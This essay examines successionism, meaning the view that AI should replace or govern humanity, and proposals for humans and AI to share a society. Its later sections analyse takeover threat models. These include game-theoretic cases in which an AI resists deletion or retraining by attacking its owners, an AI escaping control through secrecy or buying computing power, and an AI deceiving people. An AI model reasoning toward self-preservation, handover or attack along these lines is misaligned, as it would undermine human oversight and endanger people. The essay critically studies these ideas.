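Another objection is that there is no contest between humans and machines, because AI is largely hidden human work. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) defines AI as any relationship between people and technology in which an artefact appears to do human cognitive labour. The definition covers an abacus and even an alarm clock, which replaced the "knocker-upper" who woke people for work. Guest focuses on how the artefact affects human thinking. A calculator saves time for an adult who can already add, but may stop a child from learning. Electronic computers replaced the human "computers" who did calculations for NASA, but the new machines still depended on programmers, who were much easier to overlook.

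Klowden and Tao note that modern AI models rely heavily on human writing, often used without credit, and on human feedback. Saying that such a model knows more than a person may therefore be a bit like saying that a library knows more than a reader. A library contains the work of thousands of people, so we should expect it to cover more than any one of them knows.

The comparison fails when the model does something that none of those people did. A student may learn a great deal from her teachers and still surpass them. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess from the rules and games against itself, without studying human games. People built AlphaZero and chose its goal, but they couldn't have beaten it. Guest's definition also assumes part of the answer, because if AI is by definition a relationship with human thinking, no AI could be independent of humans, however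 capable it became.

Hidden labour therefore doesn't refute the claim that AI outperforms people, but it matters for deciding who deserves credit and pay. It also affects who directs events. While developers need new human writing and feedback, the people who provide them have some bargaining power, at least if they act together. They would have less if AI could learn mainly from other AI. Klowden and Tao think this would create a serious risk that models' output no longer matches reality, though mathematics might tolerate more AI-generated material than other fields because computers can check the proofs.

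## Should AI succeed humanity?

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humans as the leading form of intelligence. People could still live long, contented lives after such a change, but some successionists would accept human extinction as part of it.

Predicting that AI will take over, accepting that outcome, and working toward it are three different things. A researcher may expect AI to take over and dread it. A retired engineer may accept the prospect but do nothing to bring it closer. An employee of an AI company may help to cause it while hoping that it never happens.

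### From *Mind Children* to the "worthy successor"

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whom Hayles criticised, set out an influential early version of the idea in *Mind Children* (1988). Human culture has so far needed human brains to carry it from one generation to the next. Moravec expected intelligent machines to take over that job, improve much faster than biology allows and leave the human race behind. He thought people could be proud of such machines as their descendants, and that those who didn't want to be left behind might join them by having their minds copied.

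The British philosopher Nick Land developed a bleaker version in the 1990s. He saw capitalism as uniquely suited to creating an artificial superintelligence and ending the human species, according to Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), which summarises an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê. Lê describes this kind of thinking as an attack on human narcissism, the belief that the universe revolves around people. But the universe presumably doesn't revolve around machines either, so this is no reason to prefer them.

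In the best-known dispute about succession, which dates from about 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist". Musk testified in 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived (The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*). The remark about extinction rests on Musk's word, and he had a reason to make Page sound alarming, because he wanted the jury to believe that he helped to found OpenAI as a charitable response to Page. The physicist Max Tegmark also described an argument between the two men in *Life 3.0* (2017). He remembered Page using the word "speciesist", but in his version Page expected good results if people left digital minds free.

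Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. It would be fair to accuse someone of speciesism if they ignored a conscious machine's pain. But that accusation doesn't help justify wiping out humanity, because people's interest in staying alive would have to count fully too.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, calls it a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). He has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so it doesn't matter to him whether intelligence runs on flesh or silicon. He wants people to further the drive by developing AI as fast as possible. But the fact that the universe tends towards something doesn't mean people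 should help bring it about. Human bodies tend to wear out, and that doesn't give doctors a reason to speed up the process. It's also unclear why people would need to help if the drive is as strong as Verdon believes.

The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile. But many people who use the label mainly want faster technological progress and fewer rules, so using it is weak evidence that someone would welcome the end of humanity.

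Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises meetings about building a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. In his writing, his two main requirements are that the successor be conscious and that it keep developing new abilities and forms of value, which he calls autopoiesis. At a symposium that Vox attended, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch, and asked whether AI might carry the flame further. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), a former believer who now disagrees, describes Faggella's position as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

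These conditions give Faggella a reason to oppose a careless race, since most AI systems might fail to meet them. But neither requires kindness, so a conscious AI that kept inventing new powers and new forms of cruelty could meet both. If "morally valuable" is supposed to exclude such an AI, there is another problem, because an AI with excellent morals would presumably care about existing people and might refuse to replace them.

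Émile Torres, co-author of the TESCREAL thesis, objects to the word "successionism". In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject succession by a separate AI but still want posthumans to take over from the biological species, and hope to become those posthumans by merging with machines or uploading their minds. This difference matters much more to people who expect to be uploaded than to everyone else. A biologist at Faggella's symposium told Vox that only a select group of people would make the transition.

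### Is succession inevitable?

Richard Sutton has given one of the clearest arguments that humans can't avoid succession. He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning. In 2025 he explained the argument to Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview:

1. No government or organisation runs the whole world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
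2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. A world run by people with brain implants would fulfil this prediction, so his argument, even if sound, wouldn't show that AI will replace humans.

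Countries can agree on one prohibition without agreeing on much else, even though nobody runs the world. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Superintelligence would be much harder to ban, because it could bring far more money and power than those chemicals did. But training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can make, so a handful of governments could do a lot to enforce a ban. Sutton could reply that a ban would have to last for ever, because a developer has to succeed only once. This is persuasive if "inevitable" means within the next thousand years, but much less so if it means within the next thirty.

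Researchers will probably understand intelligence someday, since the brain shows that matter can produce it. But succession may not require that understanding. Companies built large language models without knowing in detail how they work, and might build a superintelligence the same way. Sutton thinks those models are a dead end, because they imitate people instead of learning from experience.

Even if no technical barrier stops AI progress at the human level, developers can choose to stop there. But one company's decision, such as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, doesn't bind its rivals.

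The argument relies mostly on the link between intelligence and power. Humans dominate chimpanzees largely because they are more intelligent. Among humans the link is loose, and few presidents are the cleverest people in their countries. But people differ little in intelligence, so chimpanzees may be the better comparison for superintelligence. That comparison is also imperfect, because people design AI systems, influence what they want and own the buildings they run in, while chimpanzees had no such control over humans. An AI gains resources only if it seeks them or people hand them over, and developers have some influence over both. Sutton thinks that anything intelligent has goals, and resources help with almost any goal, so his step from intelligence to power is plausible but not certain.

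Patel accepted all four steps. Someone who gave each a 90 per cent chance, assuming that the previous ones held, should give all four together only about 66 per cent:

$$0.9\times 0.9\times 0.9\times 0.9\approx 0.66$$

That is quite high enough to worry about, but it is a long way from inevitable.

Even if succession is certain to happen, it could be a disaster. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and the certainty of that outcome doesn't make it good. Sutton concedes that succession could turn out well or badly. Patel pressed him on this, pointing out that Nazis were human too, and that people who knew the next generation would be Nazis would be alarmed at handing over power. He also said that a Russian who thought the tsar was governing badly could want change and still ask what kind of change before supporting a revolution.

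Sutton has separate reasons for optimism. He considers the arrival of designed minds one of the four great stages of the universe, along with the formation of stars, planets and life, and thinks people should be proud of it. He also thinks humanity's record is poor, which makes him open to change. But such a momentous event could still be terrible, and humanity's failures don't show that AI would do better. He told Patel that people seem to have a choice between celebrating AIs as offspring and fearing them as strangers. Even if people can choose how they feel about an AI, that won't determine how it treats them.

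### The moral argument for replacement

To argue that AI should replace humans, a successionist needs a claim about what is valuable. Sutton suggested one when asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. He replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", in a Wall Street Journal essay that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes. A fuller version of the argument would be:

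1. A life has moral value because of its experiences, or because of capacities such as understanding and creativity. Its species doesn't matter.
2. AI could have much more of these experiences or capacities than humans.
3. A future that contains more of them is better.
4. A future in which AI has replaced humans could therefore be better than one in which humans remain.

The most secure claim is that a being's species doesn't determine whether its pain matters. If a friendly alien had a broken leg, hardly anyone would think its pain didn't count because it wasn't human. The conclusion is only that replacing humans with AI could be better, so it isn't a recommendation to replace anybody with the AI that companies are building now.

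An AI's abilities are a weak reason for it to replace humans if it has no experiences. It might write magnificent symphonies, but after humans had gone nobody would enjoy them. Scott Alexander, a writer with many readers in Silicon Valley, considers this danger in *Should The Future Be Human?* He thinks it might be a total loss if consciousness vanished from the universe forever. If consciousness is a basic feature of processing information, anything clever enough to outcompete humans will probably have it. But only a few kinds of processing may produce it, and Alexander notes that existing AIs have nothing like the brain waves that seem closely linked to consciousness in people. He would also be more willing to accept AI successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals. Millions of copies of one model are running at any time, and it's hard to say whether they would count as millions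 of individuals or as one.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this uncertainty. Suppose a human future is worth 1. An AI future is worth 10 if the AIs are conscious and happy, 0 if they feel nothing, and −10 if they are conscious and miserable. If the chances of these are 20, 70 and 10 per cent, the expected value of the AI future is:

$$0.2\times 10+0.7\times 0+0.1\times(-10)=1$$

If AIs had a 10% chance of being happy, and would be worth ten times as much as humans if happy and nothing otherwise, replacing humans would have no expected advantage. A successionist could assume that happy AIs would be worth 1,000 times as much, which would make the expected value of replacement 100 times that of keeping humans. But nobody knows enough about machine experience to choose the probabilities, and humans couldn't return if the guess proved wrong.

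People who take a cosmic view have an especially good reason to wait. If AI minds could flourish for a billion years, taking the first century to find out whether they feel anything would use one ten-millionth of that time. Nick Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that settling space safely matters far more than settling it soon. Successionists who accept this should find it hard to defend e/acc's hurry.

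### Adding minds and replacing people

Happy AIs could also live alongside happy humans. With the numbers above, humans and AIs together would be worth 11, and AIs alone only 10. Replacement would be worth more only if humans threatened the AIs or used resources from which AIs could get much more value. That might be true on a crowded planet, but AIs that could spread through space would give up very little by leaving the Earth to its inhabitants, because the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The AIs might need the Earth's power stations and metals before they could leave, which could cause a serious conflict for a time, but that would be a poor reason for making humans extinct.

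The argument for replacing humanity with AI would also justify killing individual people. If better experiences were enough to justify replacement, someone could painlessly kill a gloomy man and have a cheerful baby in his place. Almost everyone would call this murder. Killing the man wrongs someone who exists, while no one is wronged if the baby is never conceived. Some philosophers think creating happy lives is good in itself, so an empty galaxy is a missed opportunity. They can still think it worse to kill a person than not to create one.

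AI could succeed humanity without killing anyone. People might have fewer children until the last of them died of old age, cared for by machines. This is a much better version of the successionist case, and whether it would be acceptable depends largely on how freely people had chosen it.

### Consent and loyalty

Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed. This fits badly with his four steps, because if the most intelligent beings gain power regardless of what people want, the change isn't voluntary for anyone who objects. He also pointed out that most people already have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons. That is true, but it is a reason to give them more influence.

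A vote wouldn't settle the matter either. Although a majority can properly decide to raise everyone's taxes, it couldn't consent to death on behalf of anyone who wasn't ready to die.

Humanity's survival would be hardest to defend if AI minds already existed, mattered at least as much as people and needed the space people occupy. The philosopher Bernard Williams considered a similar case in his essay "The Human Prejudice", in which wise and well-meaning aliens conclude that the world would be better without humans. Williams thought the proper response to a human who agreed with them was "Which side are you on?"

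Loyalty to a group can't justify everything, since racists could appeal to it on behalf of their race. A mother may pay for her own child's violin lessons rather than another child's, but she may not poison the other child to free a place at music school. Similarly, people may refuse to be replaced and may do more for each other than for machines, but they may not torment a conscious machine. Loyalty becomes much harder to defend if keeping a few humans alive would mean the deaths of billions of conscious AIs. No AI company currently faces that choice, and companies could avoid creating it.

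Sutton prefers to compare AIs to children. In the Wall Street Journal essay, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Most parents would be horrified, but they also restrict what young children can do. Patel replied in his interview that good parents try to give their children sound values before the children have any power. Children also usually inherit the world because their parents die of old age, and society condemns people who hasten those deaths.

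### The humanist case

A humanist can say that people matter to people and that this needs no further justification. The Vox article argues that value is always value to someone, so there is no cosmic standpoint from which humans could be worthless. A successionist could answer that a happy machine's life would be valuable to the machine. That is a good reason to care about such a machine if it exists, but a machine that nobody has built is not deprived of anything.

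At Faggella's New York symposium, the former congressman Brad Carson said AI could be "just a tool for us" and help humans flourish. Pope Leo, in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, wrote of a duty "to remain profoundly human". Vox considers these answers insufficient because humans have always changed. Farming, for example, changed the shape of their jaws. A humanist who wants to preserve people exactly as they are has to explain why spectacles are acceptable but a brain implant isn't.

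People can oppose replacing humanity with AI without opposing every change to the human species. They can judge glasses, vaccines and implants one at a time, ask who would control them, and still object to a change that leaves no people. Families already continue through change, even though children usually differ from their grandparents in ways the grandparents dislike.

Some reasons to preserve humanity may also not depend on loyalty to humans. Chakrabarti (2025) updated an open letter to future AI systems that argues, from a standpoint not centred on humans, for preserving humanity and the ecosystem that supports it. One such reason is that humans are the surest example of conscious beings, so an AI that cared about consciousness but wasn't certain of its own would be reckless to destroy them.

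### Does the idea spread because it is comforting?

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit offers an explanation for successionism. Thinking about AI progress and its dangers is painful, especially for people who also admire the technology or work on it, and Kulveit expects ideas that relieve this pain to spread. Successionism can relieve it by presenting the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable. People who fear that their work will help to end the human race can then think of themselves as parents or pioneers.

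Some remarks fit well with Kulveit's view that distress about AI helps successionism spread. A researcher from a major AI company cheerfully told Vox that it was okay if humans didn't survive, because AI had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in a sense. Sutton's claim that people can choose to feel proud instead of horrified also sounds like advice on coping. But Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when few people worried about AI, so distress can't explain where the idea came from. To test whether distress helps the idea spread, researchers could ask the same AI workers about their fears and beliefs every year. If Kulveit is right, those who become more frightened should be more likely to adopt successionism later.

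Successionists can reply that a comforting belief may still be true, and that humanism is comforting too, since people enjoy hearing that they matter. Both replies are fair. Kulveit's explanation is a reason to check arguments for succession more carefully, but it doesn't refute any of them.

### How common is the view in AI companies?

Much of the direct evidence comes from Faggella's meetings. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that about 100 people attended one in June 2025, in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. The New York symposium, held that September at the New York Academy of Sciences, was by invitation only, and the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

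Vox concluded that successionism "is not a fringe view", but the guest list doesn't establish this. Carson attended to disagree, a journalist attended to report, and others may have been curious or wanted to meet people. Faggella told Carson that the event was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". If he was right, most of the guests supported succession, but hardly any other gathering in America would have had a majority that did. Vox also found that some guests wanted to merge with AI, while others wanted descendants who would leave humanity behind altogether.

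Headlines have sometimes described people who accept that AI may replace humanity as hoping for it. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore describes the Wall Street Journal essay, in which David A. Price called such people "cheerful apocalyptics". In the article itself, Landymore writes only that some of them are "pretty okay" with humanity being subjugated or replaced. Sutton, for one, has said so on the record, so his view is not secret.

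Musk is harder to classify. In court he called Page's attitude insane. According to Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, he posted in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software. Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to humans, though many readers thought he was endorsing their replacement. He has also said that humans will become "like pet Labradors", which at least implies that they survive.

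The biology writer Ruxandra Teslo moved to San Francisco in autumn 2026 and found successionism uncommon there, although she overheard people say that humanity's disappearance would be acceptable if something better replaced it (Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*). She more often heard the idea of a handover, in which humans survive but AI directs their future. An employee of a large AI company told her he expected this because he saw no other option after superintelligence. He thought it much better than everyone dying, though it wasn't the outcome he preferred.

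Whether humanity should hand authority to AI became a public dispute that November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and did not say how many employees agreed. She also described an old company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

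Dario Amodei rejected the report and wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) notes that, that month, Sam Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Earlier in the year, Altman and Pachocki had written that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control". The stated positions of Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore close, and each company has a commercial interest in making the other's sound worse.

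Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, confirms that Amodei's denial matches his other public statements. Mowshowitz is less satisfied with the companies' plans. He thinks every suggested alternative to handover, except not building superintelligence at all, is worse or would not last long. If he is right, an executive who sincerely opposes a handover can still help cause one by building superintelligence.

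A handover would leave humans in place for the AI to govern, so supporting one is different from supporting the replacement of humans. People can also expect a handover without wanting it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the expectation was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but that people there don't always think it is good. An anonymous staff survey would be much more informative than comments from party guests and unnamed sources, if it asked separately what employees expect, what they would accept and what they are trying to bring about.

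Even a small number of successionists could matter, depending on their jobs. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, the writer Jasmine Sun points out that very few people have the technical skills to build frontier AI, so their personal beliefs can affect everyone else. A researcher who thinks humans should step aside may have a great effect if she decides what values a model learns, but will have little if she works on speech recognition.

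## How could humans and AI systems share a society?

People who want AI to become far more capable than humans, but not to replace or rule humans, need another way to live with it. AI could be a tool under human authority, a guardian of human interests, a party with its own legal rights, or a partner that helps shape society's values. Anyone who proposes one of these roles has to explain who makes decisions, owns resources, and settles disputes, and what happens if AI becomes much more capable.

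| AI's role | Who decides | Who owns resources | Who settles disputes | If AI becomes much more capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Humans | Humans, who also own the AI | Human courts, where AI can't sue | Human control has to keep working forever |
| Guardian | AI, on people's behalf | Humans keep a protected share | No clear answer | People are safe only while AI still wants to protect them |
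| Holder of legal rights | Humans make the laws; AI runs its own affairs | Both | Courts, where either side can sue | AI may no longer gain from trade |
| Partner in shaping values | Humans have the last word | No answer | No answer | Both sides keep revising their values |

Only the proposal for legal rights has rules detailed enough to test. The arrangement that treats AI as a tool takes most of its rules from existing law, under which AI is already property. The other two arrangements depend mainly on hopes about how AI would behave.

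### AI as a tool

The "humanist superintelligence" that Suleyman wants Microsoft to build would be "a subordinate, controllable AI". Sharing a society with such a system would require few new institutions, because a company would own it and sell its services, and anyone it injured could sue the company.

Suleyman wants humanity to control AI, but in practice Microsoft's managers, its customers and various governments would give the orders. AI could therefore obey people perfectly while most people had no say in what it did. Suleyman welcomes oversight but doesn't specify which decisions the public could overrule.

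Suleyman writes that people would have to contain a self-improving system "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity", and that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to do the same. He says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to this. He prefers specialised systems with limited autonomy, but this is only a partial answer, and it means putting human control ahead of maximum capability, as Albergotti reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025). Suleyman concedes that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, so Microsoft's restraint would protect people only if its rivals showed restraint too.

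There may also be moral harm. Suleyman writes that "humans matter more than AI", and one reader of his essay on the forum LessWrong worried that Suleyman would take this to mean that nobody need care how people treat digital minds. Owning an AI that feels nothing is no worse than owning a tractor, but if some AI can suffer, its owner could mistreat it and it would have no legal protection. A society could put humans first and still protect such AI, just as many countries let people own animals but forbid cruelty to them.

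### AI as a guardian

An AI guardian would look after people without waiting for instructions, and might refuse an order that would harm them. Trustees already do something similar for children who inherit money. But unlike a dishonest trustee, whom a court can remove, a guardian more powerful than everyone else put together could stay in place against everyone's wishes.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe an arrangement of this kind in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They begin with the possibility that computers could run conscious minds very cheaply. Such a mind might think thousands of times faster than a person and feel more intense pleasure. They use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A simple utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would have to give these beings everything and let humanity die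 out if humans were no longer useful.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" suggests a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. Ordinary people might consider it at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

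Whether humans could live on 0.01 per cent of the economy depends on how much the economy grows. If it became a million times larger, that share would be a hundred times what the whole world produces today. If it became only a hundred times larger, the share would be 1 per cent of today's output, and billions of people would starve. A guaranteed minimum for every person would be safer than a fixed percentage.

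Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is to stop one side from trampling on the other later. One possible solution, they write, is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect human rights and property, and that design their successors to want the same. The danger is that small failures would add up. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of passing this wish on, the chance that it survived 100 generations would be only about 37 per cent:

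$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

Digital minds that still cared about people could correct some of these failures, but they would have to do so before those that didn't care outnumbered them.

It may also be wrong to design a mind to agree to protect someone else's privileges. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give an AI some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's genes to nature. They also think a mild concern for humans needn't cause the AI inner conflict or interfere with its other projects. They compare humans in this society to other minorities that people protect at some expense, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

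These are good replies if the preference is mild. But the AI's agreement would be poor evidence that the arrangement was fair, because a designer could make a mind that agreed to anything. People would also have to consider how well the AI's life was going.

### Life without necessary work

If a guardian did its job perfectly, people might have nothing they needed to do. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about this problem. He assumes that humanity has avoided disaster, governs itself well and has developed almost every physically possible technology, so the book is not a guide to reaching such a society or settling arguments within it.

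Bostrom thinks losing paid work, which he calls shallow redundancy, is the easier problem. People with enough money could still garden, bring up children or train for a marathon. In deep redundancy, technology also makes effort outside work unnecessary. A pill could keep people fit without exercise, a change to the brain could replace years of piano practice, and a robot might be better than parents at bringing up a child.

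He finds several things that could still make life worth living. People could enjoy great pleasure and beauty, and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they use only a club to get a ball into a hole. Their ties to other people and to traditions could also give them things to do that no machine could do for them. For example, if a girl wants her father to hear her play the violin, a robot can't listen in his place.

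Personal ties address the worry about being needed better than artificial goals do, because the girl really needs her father there. A surgeon who has spent her life saving patients may find golf a poor substitute, though hardly anyone would keep a disease going to give surgeons a purpose. But people could enjoy this life only if they had a secure claim to food, housing and everything else that machines produced.

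### Contracts and property for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting an AGI make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages it. The purpose is to protect humans, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AI has feelings. Corporations already have these rights, though they aren't generally considered conscious.

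They are worried about an AI whose aims differ from its owner's. The owner can legally delete it or retrain it, which would prevent it from achieving its aims, so it has a reason to resist. The owner can foresee this and has a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with a game in which "attack" means trying to destroy the other side or permanently take away its power:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
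|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the original race between two companies, so both sides attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects its owner to delete it.

Humans could promise not to delete AI and make it work for them instead. In a version of the game with this promise, humans get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500, which is better for the AI than the 1,000 it would get from a fight. But the promise works only for some payoffs. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 of it to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. They would then have less than 3,000, so they would do better to leave the AI alone, and it could then gain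 by attacking. Humans also give something up every day they keep the promise, so the AI has reason to expect them to break it.

Trade can make both humans and AIs better off. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a successful attack. An ordinary court could enforce a contract for one vaccine, but a contract never to attack would be useless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

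They leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. This is wrong if the discount is large enough. Suppose each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less to the AI than the one before. Then even an endless series of trades is worth only

$$\frac{3}{1-0.999}=3{,}000$$

and attacking for 5,000 is the better choice. With these numbers, the discount has to be below 0.06 per cent per trade. The same calculation applies if the AI values the future fully but thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance, after each trade, that humans will cancel its rights. If it makes thousands of trades a day, the chance per trade may be tiny. An AI that expects the next government to abolish its rights has much less reason to be patient.

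Trust matters even when trade is worth more than a successful attack. In the model, a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing, so each side does better to attack if it expects an attack. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, trading is the better choice only when the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to trade too, but if it is worth 10,000, a 17 per cent chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think granting legal rights could help by showing AI that humans intend to trade.

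They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. An older review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. This evidence supports the general idea, but people who trade are usually vulnerable to the same wars, and an advanced AI may not be.

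### When AI no longer needs the trade

An AI could be better than people at everything and still gain by hiring them. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of paid work, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. The accountant is slower but has a comparative advantage because she gives up less by doing the return.

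An AI can copy itself, so it is less likely to run short of time than of chips or electricity. If chips are scarce, it may pay people to maintain its buildings and save its chips for more valuable work. People can live without advanced chips, but they need energy to grow food and heat their homes. If energy is scarce, the AI might do better to take it from them. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails in this case.

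The cost of fighting is another reason for peace. They imagine a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent from the war, so both would prefer an agreement that split everything equally. Now suppose the AI becomes strong enough to have a 95 per cent chance of winning a war that destroys only 2 per cent. It can expect

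$$0.95\times 0.98=0.931$$

or about 93 per cent of all resources. Peace is still possible, but only if humans accept less than 7 per cent. Growing power could therefore leave people much worse off long before it gave AI a reason to attack.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights can't restrain an AI so strong that it has little to lose from a war and nothing to gain from trade. "We are dead either way," they write. They also accept that rights could help a weaker AI become this strong by letting it earn money and buy computing power. They would therefore deny AI any right to copy itself, improve itself or keep all its affairs private. The law could also forbid it to buy weapons or political influence, and require it to record how it used its computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

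Salib and Goldstein argue that rights make such penalties possible, because an AI with property has something to lose. This is true as long as the courts are strong enough to take the property away. The rules are meant to keep AI weak enough for courts to control, but the courts can enforce them only if AI is already that weak. At best the arrangement gives people time to improve their defences. For these, Salib and Goldstein suggest an off switch that might work, or a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Even an unreliable off switch would make an attack riskier for the AI. The chip system could do enormous damage if someone set it off by mistake.

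They conclude that where rights make any difference, rights are more likely to reduce the danger than increase it. This follows largely from the assumption that a moderately powerful AI without rights would almost certainly end up in conflict with humans. If developers can make an AI that accepts correction, giving it wealth of its own could create a new danger. Companies would also have less reason to spend billions of dollars on an AI that could leave to work for someone else, though people who want AI development to slow down might welcome that.

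### Values that both sides shape

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who work mainly at institutes in Beijing, doubt that a superintelligence would keep to values it had no part in choosing. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, they propose that people and AI revise their values together, which they call co-alignment. Automated tools would find and explain differences between an AI's values and people's, and humans would make the final decisions. Developers would also give AI a sense of self and empathy, so that it would care about people without being told to.

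They compare this to raising a child, and want developers to start while AI is still controllable. Members of the group have built agents that put others' interests first in some conflicts, but this is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. They also warn that an AI that understands what people think and feel could use that understanding to deceive them.

Under Zeng and colleagues' principles, people should respect AI's privacy and adapt the law, AI should be altruistic and accept constraints, and both should trust each other and work together. Zeng and colleagues call this a "very initial design", and it has no rules about who owns a data centre or who decides whether someone has broken an agreement. Some of the principles also conflict. People can't check an AI's values without examining how it works, and its right to privacy might prevent that. Salib and Goldstein would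 limit its privacy, because an AI could use secrecy to develop dangerous abilities.

It is also unclear how humans can have the final say if AI helps to shape society's values. AI is only an adviser if people can reject every change it suggests, but if it is much more persuasive than they are, they might always agree with it even though they have the final say. A legislature could reduce this danger by making people wait several years before adopting a major change and letting them hear objections from sources the AI doesn't control.

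Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees harmony, even if humans do their part. Their proposal is therefore mostly a hope, but they take seriously the possibility that people's values are mistaken. If researchers found good evidence that AI could suffer, co-alignment would give people a reason to reconsider how they treat it. Suleyman's essay doesn't allow for this question.

### Ten million copies with a vote

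If AI had a formal vote on a society's laws, someone would have to decide how to count it. Suppose a society has one million human voters, and one AI makes ten million copies of itself. If everyone has one vote, the copies' share is

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{11{,}000{,}000}\approx 91\%$$

The copies might agree on most things, so one AI's opinions could determine taxes and the law of property.

Public money raises a similar problem. A budget of $20 billion a year would give a million people $20,000 each. If they had to share it equally with ten million AI copies, each would get about $1,800, which might be plenty for a copy but not enough for a person. Giving the money to whoever would benefit most from it could be worse for people. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one person needs for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year.

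*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Shulman and Bostrom for apparently confusing one mind that outweighs a human with many minds that do so together. The distinction matters for a shared society because copies of an AI that outnumbered people could win every election if they were treated as equals, even if no copy were happier or more important than a person.

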